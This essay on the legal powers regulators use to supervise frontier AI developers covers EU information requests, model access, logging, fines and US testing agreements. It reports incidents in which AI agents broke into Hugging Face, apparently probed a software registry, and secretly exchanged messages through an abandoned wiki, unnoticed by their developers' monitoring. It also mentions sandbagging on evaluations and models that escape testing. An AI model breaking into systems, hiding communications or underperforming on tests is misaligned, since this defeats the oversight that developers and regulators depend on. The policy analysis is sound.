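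Officials therefore rely on others to tell them where to look, most obviously the company itself. Under Article 55, a company whose model carries systemic risk must promptly tell the AI Office about any serious incident. In 2026, AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, caused several incidents that tested this duty.

OpenAI reported the most serious incident, in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. But it filed no formal report on an earlier incident involving the software registry RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Independent researchers made the RubyGems incident public. They said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said it could not confirm this and that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks.

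In a third case, OpenAI's agents used an abandoned German website to exchange messages for two months. Press accounts conflict on whether the company reported it. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites a Commission spokesman who confirmed on 7 September that a report had arrived but would not say when OpenAI had sent it. Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the incident. The spokesman's confirmation is probably the better evidence. Outside researchers discovered the agents' activity, which neither OpenAI's monitoring nor the AI Office had caught.

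It is also unclear when the duty applies. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets a deadline of five days for cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. As The Next Web points out, it has no obvious deadline for a model that does something its developer never intended without causing measurable harm. Such cases are the early warnings a regulator would most like to have. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Act required a report on the Hugging Face incident but may not require one on the next. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, observe that companies in effect decide how, when and what to report. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed in the United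 States so far would not cover events like these.

Complaints and whistleblower reports don't depend on the company's own judgement. The AI Office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for downstream providers (businesses that build products on someone else's model), according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Customers and downstream providers can report only what they see in a released model, but an employee can report on an unreleased one and name the document that the AI Office should request, which largely solves the circularity. However, the employee risks retaliation, and European protection may not help an engineer who works in San Francisco.

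Expert alerts have a different weakness. The Commission appointed 60 experts to the scientific panel, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They can connect public research with scattered reports and spot a pattern that officials have missed. If they need confidential information to confirm it, they have to ask the Commission to request it from the company and substantiate their need, so again they may need the information to justify asking for it. When the panel held a special meeting on the loss-of-control incidents on 9 October 2026, the incidents were already public. Its members were concerned that many others might go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews article.

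A small amount of standing access would help more than any of these channels. If developers had to send the AI Office a list with the title and date of every major test they ran, but no results, officials could ask for a particular report and explain why they wanted it. The list would reveal few secrets. A company could still leave a test off it, but that would be a clear breach, and a whistleblower could easily prove it.

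### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office used Article 91 within weeks of gaining its powers. Sources date the first requests differently, apparently because they describe different events. Mätzler says that the AI Office sent them on 24 August 2026, under the title "Simple request for information". Virkkunen confirmed that they went out that week, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August. Huxiu's Chinese legal commentary *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) gives 29 August, which seems to be when Virkkunen confirmed the requests in public. The Commission announced on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

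Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the companies receiving the European Commission's requests were in the United States, Europe and Asia. The Commission did not name them. Huxiu lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the recipients, but Virkkunen told Euractiv only that some developers of the "most advanced" models had received questions about security. Others had not, because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

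The security questions covered how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they handle outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. The more than 30 companies had to explain how they complied with EU copyright rules. Virkkunen said the Commission had picked developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

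Anyone could check the Commission's reason for the copyright requests, because a missing summary is publicly visible. No public document would have shown whether a company protected its model weights properly, but the Commission could still ask because Article 91 requires only a purpose for the request. Euractiv reports that the Commission must send a second request before it can fine a company for ignoring a simple one.

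The AI Office asked more pointed questions in the autumn, about incidents that summer in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models entered outside organisations' systems during tests. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents about the incidents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, who cites Euronews. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission sent further questions in November, asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

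Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that by 6 December the Commission was assessing the replies and could open formal investigations that month. More than three months had passed since the first requests. That is slow given that developers now replace their models every few months, though it may be reasonable for a new office handling its first cases.

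A company's answer to an information request is still its own account. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk describes, signatories including the computer scientist Stuart Russell make the same point about the Act in general, saying that its most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing use and test results.

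### Models still in testing

The companies could object to the autumn requests on the legal ground that the incidents happened during testing, since the AI Act exempts some research. Article 2(6) excludes models that a developer creates and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity before a model goes on the market or into service, but this exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

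Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. Bot Mutiny reports that he thinks it is a stretch to say a company has put an agent into service when the agent escaped. Huxiu notes that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. OpenAI has said that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal research model that it never released.

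The Commission takes a broader view. It told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that providers must manage a model's systemic risks "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". An unnamed official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could do so if a model escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

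Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, agrees that the Commission has the powers it needs. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus. Gori describes the Act as product legislation, which depends on a company placing something on the market.

Scannell's reading of the text seems better for a model that a company never releases. A model can affect a market without being offered on it, and nobody offered the escaped agents to customers. The sentence about real-world testing doesn't clearly help the Commission either, because the Act defines such testing as a deliberate, temporary trial outside the laboratory. The lifecycle argument is stronger when the company later releases the same model, because the provider then has to answer for how it assessed the risks.

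The requests may be lawful even if a fine for the escape would not be. OpenAI and Anthropic both have models on the European market, and Article 55 requires them to secure those models and manage their risks. If the same teams and containment software handle released and unreleased models, a failure in testing is relevant to whether the company meets its duties for the released ones, so the AI Office could ask about it. This argument would not obviously entitle the Office to evaluate the unreleased model.

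The EU courts may eventually have to settle the question. If they agree with Scannell, the AI Office will have the least access to the models that outsiders know least about. Wills's proposed scheme would avoid this gap because its obligations would begin with large-scale training.

### Constitutional limits in the United States

American agencies can already demand information for cause. *FTC Demands Answers From OpenAI and Anthropic About AI Safety* (Cerrudo, 2026) reported that the Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed both companies in October 2026 over possible violations of consumer protection law. If Congress gave an AI agency standing access, it would have to respect the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches and protects businesses as well as homes.

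Demands for documents raise the fewest difficulties. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court allowed an agency to demand records if the inquiry is within its authority, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant. The agency does not have to suspect a violation and may demand records just to make sure there is none. American law deals with the circularity much as Article 91 does, by requiring relevance instead of suspicion.

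In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a warrantless police inspection of a Brooklyn junkyard that uncovered stolen vehicle parts. The Court reasoned that junkyards were a "closely regulated" business, whose owners could expect less privacy. Even in such a business, the government must have a substantial interest in regulating it, and warrantless inspections must be necessary to the regulatory scheme. The law must also provide an adequate substitute for a warrant by giving owners notice that inspections will happen and limiting inspectors' discretion over time, place and scope.

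The Court read the exception for closely regulated industries narrowly in *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). A city ordinance required hotels to show their guest registers to the police on demand, and a hotel owner who refused could be arrested on the spot. The Court struck the ordinance down by five votes to four because owners could not have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced a penalty. It said it had recognised only four closely regulated industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards. It declined to add hotels, partly because it found that running one poses no clear and significant risk to public welfare.

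An AI agency could argue that frontier models do pose such a risk. But the industry has no long history of close regulation, and the Court in *Burger* disapproved of the broad discretion that makes supervision attractive to Wills. Congress would be safer assuming that the exception does not apply. The agency could then make its demands in writing and let the company challenge them before a judge or another neutral official. It could ask for a warrant if it feared that someone would destroy evidence. Routine supervision could work under these rules because most of it consists of reading documents and holding meetings. Few companies would want to litigate every request from an agency they deal with each week.

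A company could also object that its secrets are property. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that such property can include trade secrets. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency research data in order to register its pesticides. Between 1972 and 1978, data that a company marked as trade secrets were guaranteed confidentiality by law. The Court held that breaking this guarantee could be a taking. From 1978, companies could see in the law how the agency might use and disclose their data. A company that submitted data anyway, in return for the right to sell its product, could not reasonably expect more secrecy than the law offered.

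If an agency reads a secret but keeps it confidential, the owner retains most of its value, so delegated access is much easier to defend than publication. It would also help if Congress stated in advance what the agency may do with the information, though advance notice may not justify every demand. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), which concerned raisins, the Supreme Court declined to treat the right to sell ordinary produce as a special benefit for which the government could demand property in return. It described *Monsanto* as a case about hazardous substances. A developer would presumably argue that its model is more like ordinary produce than a hazardous substance.

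Tobacco companies won on similar grounds in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), when a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required them to give the state the ingredients of each brand and allowed the state to publish them. The companies were already giving the federal government a combined list of ingredients in confidence.

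## What a supervisor can order, from a letter to a recall

A right to demand information achieves little if the company can answer badly and carry on as before. Supervision laws therefore add other powers, from a standing order to send in figures to an order to take a product off the market. Agencies use the milder powers constantly because they take little effort. The harshest would hurt customers as well as the company, so a company may doubt that an agency will ever use them.

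### Reports and document requests

Regular reports let a supervisor notice a change without suspecting anything in advance. If a developer reports each month how many requests its weapons filter blocked, and the count halves after an update, the supervisor can ask why. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out how the Commission investigates developers of general-purpose models, also provides for live data. Officials decide how and for how long a developer shares this data through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another.

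The easiest way to make a report less informative is to change what each figure counts. If a company moves doubtful cases out of the "blocked" category, the count falls even though the filter works as before. Accident reports can also come too late. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of it from a corporate blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

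A document request can obtain records that standard forms don't cover, such as the email in which an engineer objected to a release. But companies can respond late, send far too much, or read the request narrowly. If an agency asks for "evaluations of hacking ability", the company's lawyers may decide that an engineer's informal experiment was not an evaluation and leave it out. Careful definitions prevent some of this, but each round of follow-up questions takes weeks. The threat of a fine for misleading answers helps only if the agency can show that an answer was misleading, which usually requires another source.

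### Interviews and inspections

In an interview, an engineer can explain in ten minutes which of 400 test results worried the team. Interviewers can also put the same question to two people and compare the answers. It matters who chooses the witness, because a company will prefer to send a well-prepared manager who was not present when the decision was made. Under the UK's Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom, the communications regulator, can require a company's officers and employees to attend an interview during an investigation. It can also require a company to name a senior manager responsible for answering an information demand. If the company then commits an offence by ignoring the demand, that manager may be criminally liable for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent the offence.

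Inspections give a company less time to conceal problems. Article 69 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, lets Commission officials enter the premises of the largest platforms and search engines, copy records, seal rooms and require explanations of algorithms and computer systems. But a company that keeps its records elsewhere can cut off access to them remotely. Bloomberg reported in 2018 that Uber staff in San Francisco had remotely locked computers in the company's foreign offices, often during police raids. An AI developer's documents and weights are also on remote servers, so an inspector at its Brussels office might find little except laptops.

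The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models gives the Commission no express power to enter premises or compel interviews. This probably matters less than it seems, because many of the relevant staff work in the United States, where EU officials could not force entry anyway. The Commission has to rely more on remote access to the model.

### Testing the model directly

The European Commission's *Article 92*, part of its online edition of the Act, mentions only APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code" as means of this access. When the Commission demands access, Article 2 of its regulation requires the decision to specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions. The access must also be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives.

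The first option is an API, which lets the examiner's software send thousands of prompts, as a customer's program would. This is enough for most black-box testing. Source code shows the rules that programmers wrote around the model, including any that send risky requests to a different, safer model. An examiner who saw only the answers might attribute them to the wrong model.

Examiners with access to the weights can measure activations or fine-tune the model to find out whether it can still do a task that it refuses. The regulation does not require the developer to send a copy of the weights to Brussels. The Commission can set the conditions of access in its decision, so examiners could work on the developer's servers.

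Access to the infrastructure that hosts the model helps examiners check that they are testing the version customers use, with the same settings and filters. A company could otherwise connect them to a specially prepared copy.

The Commission can also ask to inspect and modify "the system state" while the model is running. The regulation does not define the term, but for an AI agent it presumably includes the agent's instructions, notes and the files it is working on. An examiner could pause an agent halfway through a task, delete anything in its notes that suggests it is being tested, and see whether it behaves differently.

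Finally, access may include everything the developer allows its own employees. Staff usually have the best tools and the least restricted versions of a model, and under this clause the supervisor's access improves as those tools do. The clause also makes it harder for a company to claim that a kind of access is technically impossible when its own researchers use it every day.

The business association AI & Partners objected that the standard would vary from one company to another, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026). It would, and a developer could exploit this by restricting what its own staff can access. But the final text says that access is "not limited to" what employees have, so the company's internal rules do not limit what a supervisor can be given.

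The most important omission is that the final regulation does not say the Commission can test a model both before and after the developer adds its safety measures. Uuk (2026) asked for this in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology. A developer whose own staff use an unrestricted version would still find it hard to refuse the Commission access to that version, especially because the developer must ensure that no technical or other constraint "materially" impedes an appropriate evaluation.

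### Speed and deadlines

A developer could grant every kind of access on the list and still make the evaluation useless by slowing the connection. The Commission's decision may therefore set minimum requirements for performance, latency (the delay before each response) and throughput (the number of responses in a given time).

Running the 30,000 trials without a failure that rule out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 would take three and a half days at one answer every ten seconds, or 50 minutes at ten answers a second. Latency matters more for agents because they work in steps. If an agent needs 300 responses to finish a task, an extra 20 seconds per response adds 100 minutes to a single trial.

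The developer must provide access "without undue delay" and within the time limit in the decision. Without a deadline, a company could stall for four months and then hand over a model it was about to retire. The regulation does not set a length for the evaluation itself. Uuk asked for longer periods for models with systemic risk and a right to extend them, but the final text leaves the matter to each decision.

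### Switching off the logs

Developers normally log each prompt and answer, with the time and the account that sent the prompt. Article 2(3) lets the Commission require a developer to disable any logging that could track or record the Commission's access, as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A developer that could read the logs might copy the test questions and train its model on them. It could also work out what the officials suspected and prepare its defence before they had finished.

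CCIA Europe, a trade association for computer, communications and internet companies, asked the Commission to delete this power. Its response, *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), argued that logs are essential to security and that the AI Act itself requires developers to protect their most capable models. Other laws may also require companies to keep logs.

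The objection is strongest when examiners can access the weights. If someone stole an examiner's password while logging was off, the developer might never learn that a thief had copied the model. CCIA Europe suggested confidentiality commitments and controlled testing environments instead. A commitment would do little to stop a company that wanted to cheat, but a controlled environment could work if the Commission had a say in how it was built.

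The draft would have let the Commission order a developer to "disable and remove" logging, but the final regulation has only "disable". This leaves room for a compromise in which the Commission has the company stop recording prompts and answers but keep recording who connected and how much data left the servers. Article 2 does not require the Commission to choose this option, although it would address most of the security objection.

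Officials cannot tell from outside whether logging is off, so they may need access to the infrastructure to check. A model may also recognise a test even if its developer does not. Uuk cites METR, a non-profit evaluator, which wrote that its tests of OpenAI's o3 were "not robust to sandbagging by the model".

### What the industry changed

CCIA Europe wanted APIs to be the preferred method of access and deeper access to be a last resort. It read the Act too narrowly, because the AI Office may evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks without first finding the developer's documents insufficient. The association had more success on procedural points than on limiting the depth of access.

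| Subject | Draft of March 2026 | What CCIA Europe wanted | Final text of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee-level access | Included | APIs preferred, deeper access as a last resort | Kept, with access "appropriate to the objectives" |
| Logging | "Disable and remove" | No such power | "Disable" |
| Live data | Commission sets the method | Delete, or consult the developer | Commission may invite proposals first |
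| Interim measures | Included | Delete, or add a hearing and a stricter test of urgency | Kept |
| Time to answer preliminary findings | At least 14 days | At least four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases | At least 21 days |
| Length of the answer | 50 pages | Exceptions for complex cases | 50 pages |
| Reopening a closed case | "At any time" | Only for significant new evidence | "At any time" removed, but the list of grounds is still open-ended |

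An extra week is a small concession to a developer that may have to answer hundreds of pages of technical findings, but the developer can ask for an extension, and supporting evidence does not count towards the 50-page limit. The Commission apparently rejected the argument that employee-level access would set a dangerous precedent. It was probably right to keep that access, because prompts alone can easily miss a suppressed ability.

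### Interim measures

An investigation may take months or years, and a dangerous model could do harm in the meantime. Article 5(3) of the European Commission's regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. To do so, the Commission must make a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence suggests one at first sight. The matter must also be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

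If a new model began helping people break into hospital networks, for example, the Commission could try to stop its sale before working out which of the developer's procedures had failed. The developer could ask the EU courts to suspend the order, or release a slightly altered model under another name and argue that the order did not cover it.

CCIA Europe's main objection is that the Commission gave itself this power. An implementing regulation can only fill in the details of the law it implements, and the AI Act does not mention interim measures against general-purpose models. The Digital Services Act, by contrast, has an article on interim measures. The Commission could answer that Article 93 of the AI Act already allows it to restrict a model, and that an interim measure is a faster, temporary version of that restriction. But the Act authorised the Commission to write rules for evaluations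 and for proceedings that may end in a fine, and an emergency ban does not obviously fall under either. The objection is serious, and a company facing such a ban would almost certainly raise it in court.

The association also complained that developers would have no right to a hearing first. Other EU law partly addresses this complaint. A recital (explanatory passage) of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, says developers should have the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's general market surveillance regulation. That article normally gives a company at least ten working days to be heard. In an emergency, authorities can act without a hearing, but they must then hear the company as soon as possible and review the measure.

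Uuk supported interim measures but criticised their timing. The Commission can order them only before it opens formal proceedings, so it may lack an emergency power if a danger becomes apparent during a case. The final text kept this limit. The Act's list of grounds for a fine also does not expressly include disobeying an interim measure, so the Commission would have to fine the company for the underlying infringement or find another ground on the list.

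### Corrective orders

A corrective order requires a company to fix a problem. Article 93 of the EU AI Act calls these orders "requests", but a developer that ignores one risks a fine. The European Commission can request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and appointing an EU representative. If an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can request measures to reduce that risk. The Commission can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

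Article 55, which contains the extra safety duties for the most capable models, is missing from this list. If a developer protects its model's weights poorly, the Commission can fine it for breaking Article 55, but it seems to need an evaluation before it can request a specific security improvement. Withdrawing the model is a harsher remedy, yet Article 93 doesn't require an evaluation for it, only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably not accept a withdrawal if better security would have solved the problem.

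A developer can avoid an order by offering commitments during a structured dialogue, and the Commission can make these binding. The company knows its own systems and can often design a better remedy than officials could, but it may also offer commitments too vague for anyone to prove a breach. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, warns that if the first dialogues produce vague assurances, developers will conclude that the AI Office does not want a confrontation. Officials could do almost nothing with a promise to "strengthen monitoring", but they could enforce a promise to detect 95% of a defined set of attacks by 1 March, as measured by a test that the AI Office runs.

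### Fines

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the developer acted intentionally or negligently, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for withholding information or refusing access, but Article 101 sets the same 3% maximum for those offences as for breaking the Act's other rules. This is sensible, because a company hiding a serious violation could otherwise reduce its fine by refusing access.

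Christoph calculates that a fine of 3% of turnover would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The maximum fine is based on the previous year's turnover, so it deters a fast-growing company less. If turnover rises tenfold in a year, the maximum is 0.3% of current turnover.

Daily penalties would put more pressure on a developer that refuses to comply. The AI Act mentions "periodic penalty payments", but Uuk pointed out that neither the Act nor the draft regulation said when the Commission could impose them or how large they could be. The final regulation does not say either. The company can therefore weigh a fine, as a known cost, against the value of delay. It can also challenge the fine in the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

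Fines also take time. The Commission opened its first formal case under the Digital Services Act in December 2023, against the social network X, and fined the company €120 million two years later. AI developers would release several new models in that time.

### Withdrawal and recall

Under the AI Act, withdrawing an AI system means stopping further supply, while recalling it means getting it back from customers or disabling it. For a model that runs only on its developer's servers, either would largely mean switching off access in the EU. Recall is much harder if the developer has published the weights, because it can delete its own download page but not the copies on other people's computers. CCIA Europe similarly said that interim measures could be technically unworkable for open-source models.

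In September 2026, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

The threat of a recall becomes less credible as more businesses depend on a model. If hospitals and software companies have built products on it, a recall harms them too, and they will lobby against it. A narrower restriction is easier to carry out. For example, the Commission might ask a developer to stop selling a model as an unsupervised agent but let customers keep using it for translation. Even a complete withdrawal from the market might not stop the developer from using the model internally, where it could still escape or help build its successor.

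### Powers over other algorithms

Other regulators already have powers to examine algorithms, though mostly ones that recommend posts or moderate content.

| Law | Access to the technology | Largest fine | How officials can stop the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Up to and beyond employee-level access | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Commission requests restriction, withdrawal or recall |
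| EU Digital Services Act, largest platforms | Databases, algorithms and explanations, with inspections | 6% of turnover | Temporary restriction through a national court, in extreme cases |
| UK Online Safety Act | Information, remote viewing of tests, inspections | 10% of turnover or £18 million | Court order against the service or businesses that support it |
| China's interim measures on generative AI | Explanations of data and algorithms, with technical assistance | Set by other laws | Authorities order a suspension |

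Ofcom can require a company to let it watch remotely, in real time, how the company's systems and algorithms operate. It can also specify a test and watch the results as the company runs it, after giving at least seven days' notice. This protects secrets fairly well, because the company's staff keep control of the system. But they also have at least a week to prepare, and Ofcom sees only the test it thought to request. An AI examiner would often need to see the result of one test and immediately try another, which Article 2 of the EU regulation allows.

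Ofcom's powers also depend on its leverage over the company. In October 2025 it fined 4chan, an American message board, £20,000 for failing to answer information requests, plus £100 a day for up to 60 days. The site refused to pay and had already sued Ofcom in an American court. A large AI developer has more customers and assets in Britain, so it would have more to lose by doing the same.

The Commission's monitoring power under Article 72 of the Digital Services Act is closer to standing supervision. The Commission can order a large platform to give access to its databases and algorithms and explain them, and to keep any documents needed to check compliance. In January 2025 it told X to hand over internal documents about its recommendation system and to preserve documents about future changes to it for the rest of the year. It also asked for access to some of X's commercial APIs. A preservation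 order takes little effort, and it prevents a company from answering a later request by saying it routinely deletes old files. The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models has no equivalent.

China's rules are broader but much less detailed. Under Article 19 of its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, providers must cooperate with official inspections and provide technical and data support. They must also explain the source, size and types of their training data, their rules for labelling it and how their algorithms work. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential, but the article does not require them to state a reason or try a less intrusive method first.

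It is unclear how much Chinese officials can learn from these explanations, but companies that want to launch services that can influence public opinion have a strong reason to be helpful, because those services need a security assessment and their algorithms must be registered. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials were testing companies' models with questions, many of them about politically sensitive subjects. Access that could reveal a dangerous capability can therefore also serve censorship, which strengthens the case for listing the permitted purposes in law.

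### Silicon Valley Bank

Supervisors can have excellent access to information and still fail to act on it. Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, collapsed on 10 March 2023, a day after customers withdrew more than $40 billion. According to the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of its own supervision of the bank, it had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. These findings are formal notices of problems that a bank has to fix.

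Supervisors had found several of the weaknesses that contributed to the collapse. In late 2021 they criticised how the bank planned for a sudden loss of deposits, and in 2022 they found serious faults in its board's oversight and its risk management. That summer they lowered its management rating and began preparing a formal agreement that would have required it to improve. They had not completed the agreement when the bank failed about seven months later.

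When the bank's own model indicated that rising interest rates could badly hurt the bank, managers changed the model's assumptions about how long customers would leave their money there. The measured risk fell, although the bank still held the same investments.

The review blamed the bank's managers first, but it also concluded that supervisors had not fully understood the bank's weaknesses or done enough to make it fix the ones they found. Supervisory staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. Some of that caution is reasonable, since a supervisor who acts on a weak suspicion can damage a sound company. But a bank run or an accident with an AI model can happen before officials have time to gather more evidence.

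The number of findings may have been part of the problem. A list of 31 findings does not show a manager which one could destroy the bank. Supervisors also had not issued a finding about the bank's exposure to rising interest rates, though they planned to. An agency that supervises AI developers could rank its findings by the harm they might cause and give each serious one a deadline. If the developer missed a deadline, a senior official would have to order a remedy or explain in writing why not. Automatic fines would be riskier, because an examiner who thought a fine too harsh might leave the problem out of the report.

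## Where access depends on the developer's consent

The European Commission has been able to demand access to general-purpose models since August 2026. Officials in Washington and London have no such general power, so they can test most closed models only with the developers' consent. Agreements with developers have given government testers early access to some of the most capable models, including versions without safeguards. But these agreements are easy to interrupt, as Britain found in September 2026.

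### CAISI's agreements

The main American testing body is CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In autumn 2026 its name changed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which uses President Trump's preferred term for AI.

The first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

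NIST says developers "frequently" give models with reduced or removed safeguards to CAISI, its AI testing center. This corresponds to AL1, the lowest of Charnock and colleagues' three access levels. NIST does not mention access to weights or activations, so most of CAISI's testing of these models was probably black-box.

In return for access, a developer gets testers who know things its own staff may not. A company cannot easily judge how dangerous a model's answer about nuclear weapons is when the facts needed to check it are classified. CAISI can test in classified settings and bring in specialists from other agencies.

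Voluntary access can be useful. In 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. An intruder who combined them with an attack on the model itself could take over a user's session about half the time and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

Testers may not get enough time. Charnock and colleagues recommend at least 20 business days but note that outside testers had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. NIST's announcement does not name the models CAISI evaluated or give the length of the evaluations, so the public cannot tell whether government testers had more time with 2026 models.

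CAISI does not need anyone's consent to test a model whose weights are public. It could download models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and run them on its own computers, and it published an evaluation of them in September 2025. American officials can therefore study the internals of a Chinese open model more freely than those of an American closed one. But they have no access to DeepSeek's internal test results or staff.

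### Executive Order 14409

In June 2026 Trump created a second route to early access and put the security agencies in charge of it. Executive Order 14409 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026) required them to develop a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model".

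The developer of a covered model can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together.

An earlier draft set the period at 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware. The law firm Fenwick notes in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that a public release typically follows the partners' early access, so the total delay can exceed 30 days. Thirty calendar days contain about 21 working days, just over the minimum that Charnock and colleagues recommend. But 30 days is the maximum, so a developer could offer only a week.

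The threshold depends only on hacking ability. If a model were bad at hacking but good at explaining how to grow a pathogen, the NSA would have no reason to designate it. CAISI's agreements would have to cover such a model, since they address national security risks more broadly.

A developer can refuse to take part without breaking the order, which says that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, warns in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that voluntary participation could leave gaps if major developers decline, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short.

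None of the largest developers objected in public, and Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order. Refusing might also have lost them business, because the federal government is an important customer for many of these companies. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration had also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. A developer that knows this may hesitate to refuse even a formally voluntary request. Informal pressure can secure access, but it gives the company no clear standard to meet and no obvious decision to appeal.

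The order makes access subject to confidentiality and intellectual-property requirements. But under a standard clause at the end, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. If an official leaked a developer's secrets, the developer would have to rely on its own agreement or on other laws.

### A secret framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the order's deadline (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026). More than a month later, the White House still had not published it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for the records and reached an agreement with the government in September. But the White House then declined to produce key documents (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information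 on AI Testing Framework*).

The good reasons for keeping test questions secret don't justify hiding the terms on which companies hand over their models. Outsiders would need those terms to judge whether the reviews are serious.

The NSA both helps set the threshold and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the government can catch a mistake. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards independently. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from developers. The agencies would still make the final decision. The paper also proposes that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, since early access to a powerful model is valuable and the order does not say who qualifies for it.

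### The September accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is two pages long and creates no new legal requirements. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that the companies agreed to set up:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, in training and in use.
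- An internal team checks that those controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses them too.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that staff fix the problems.

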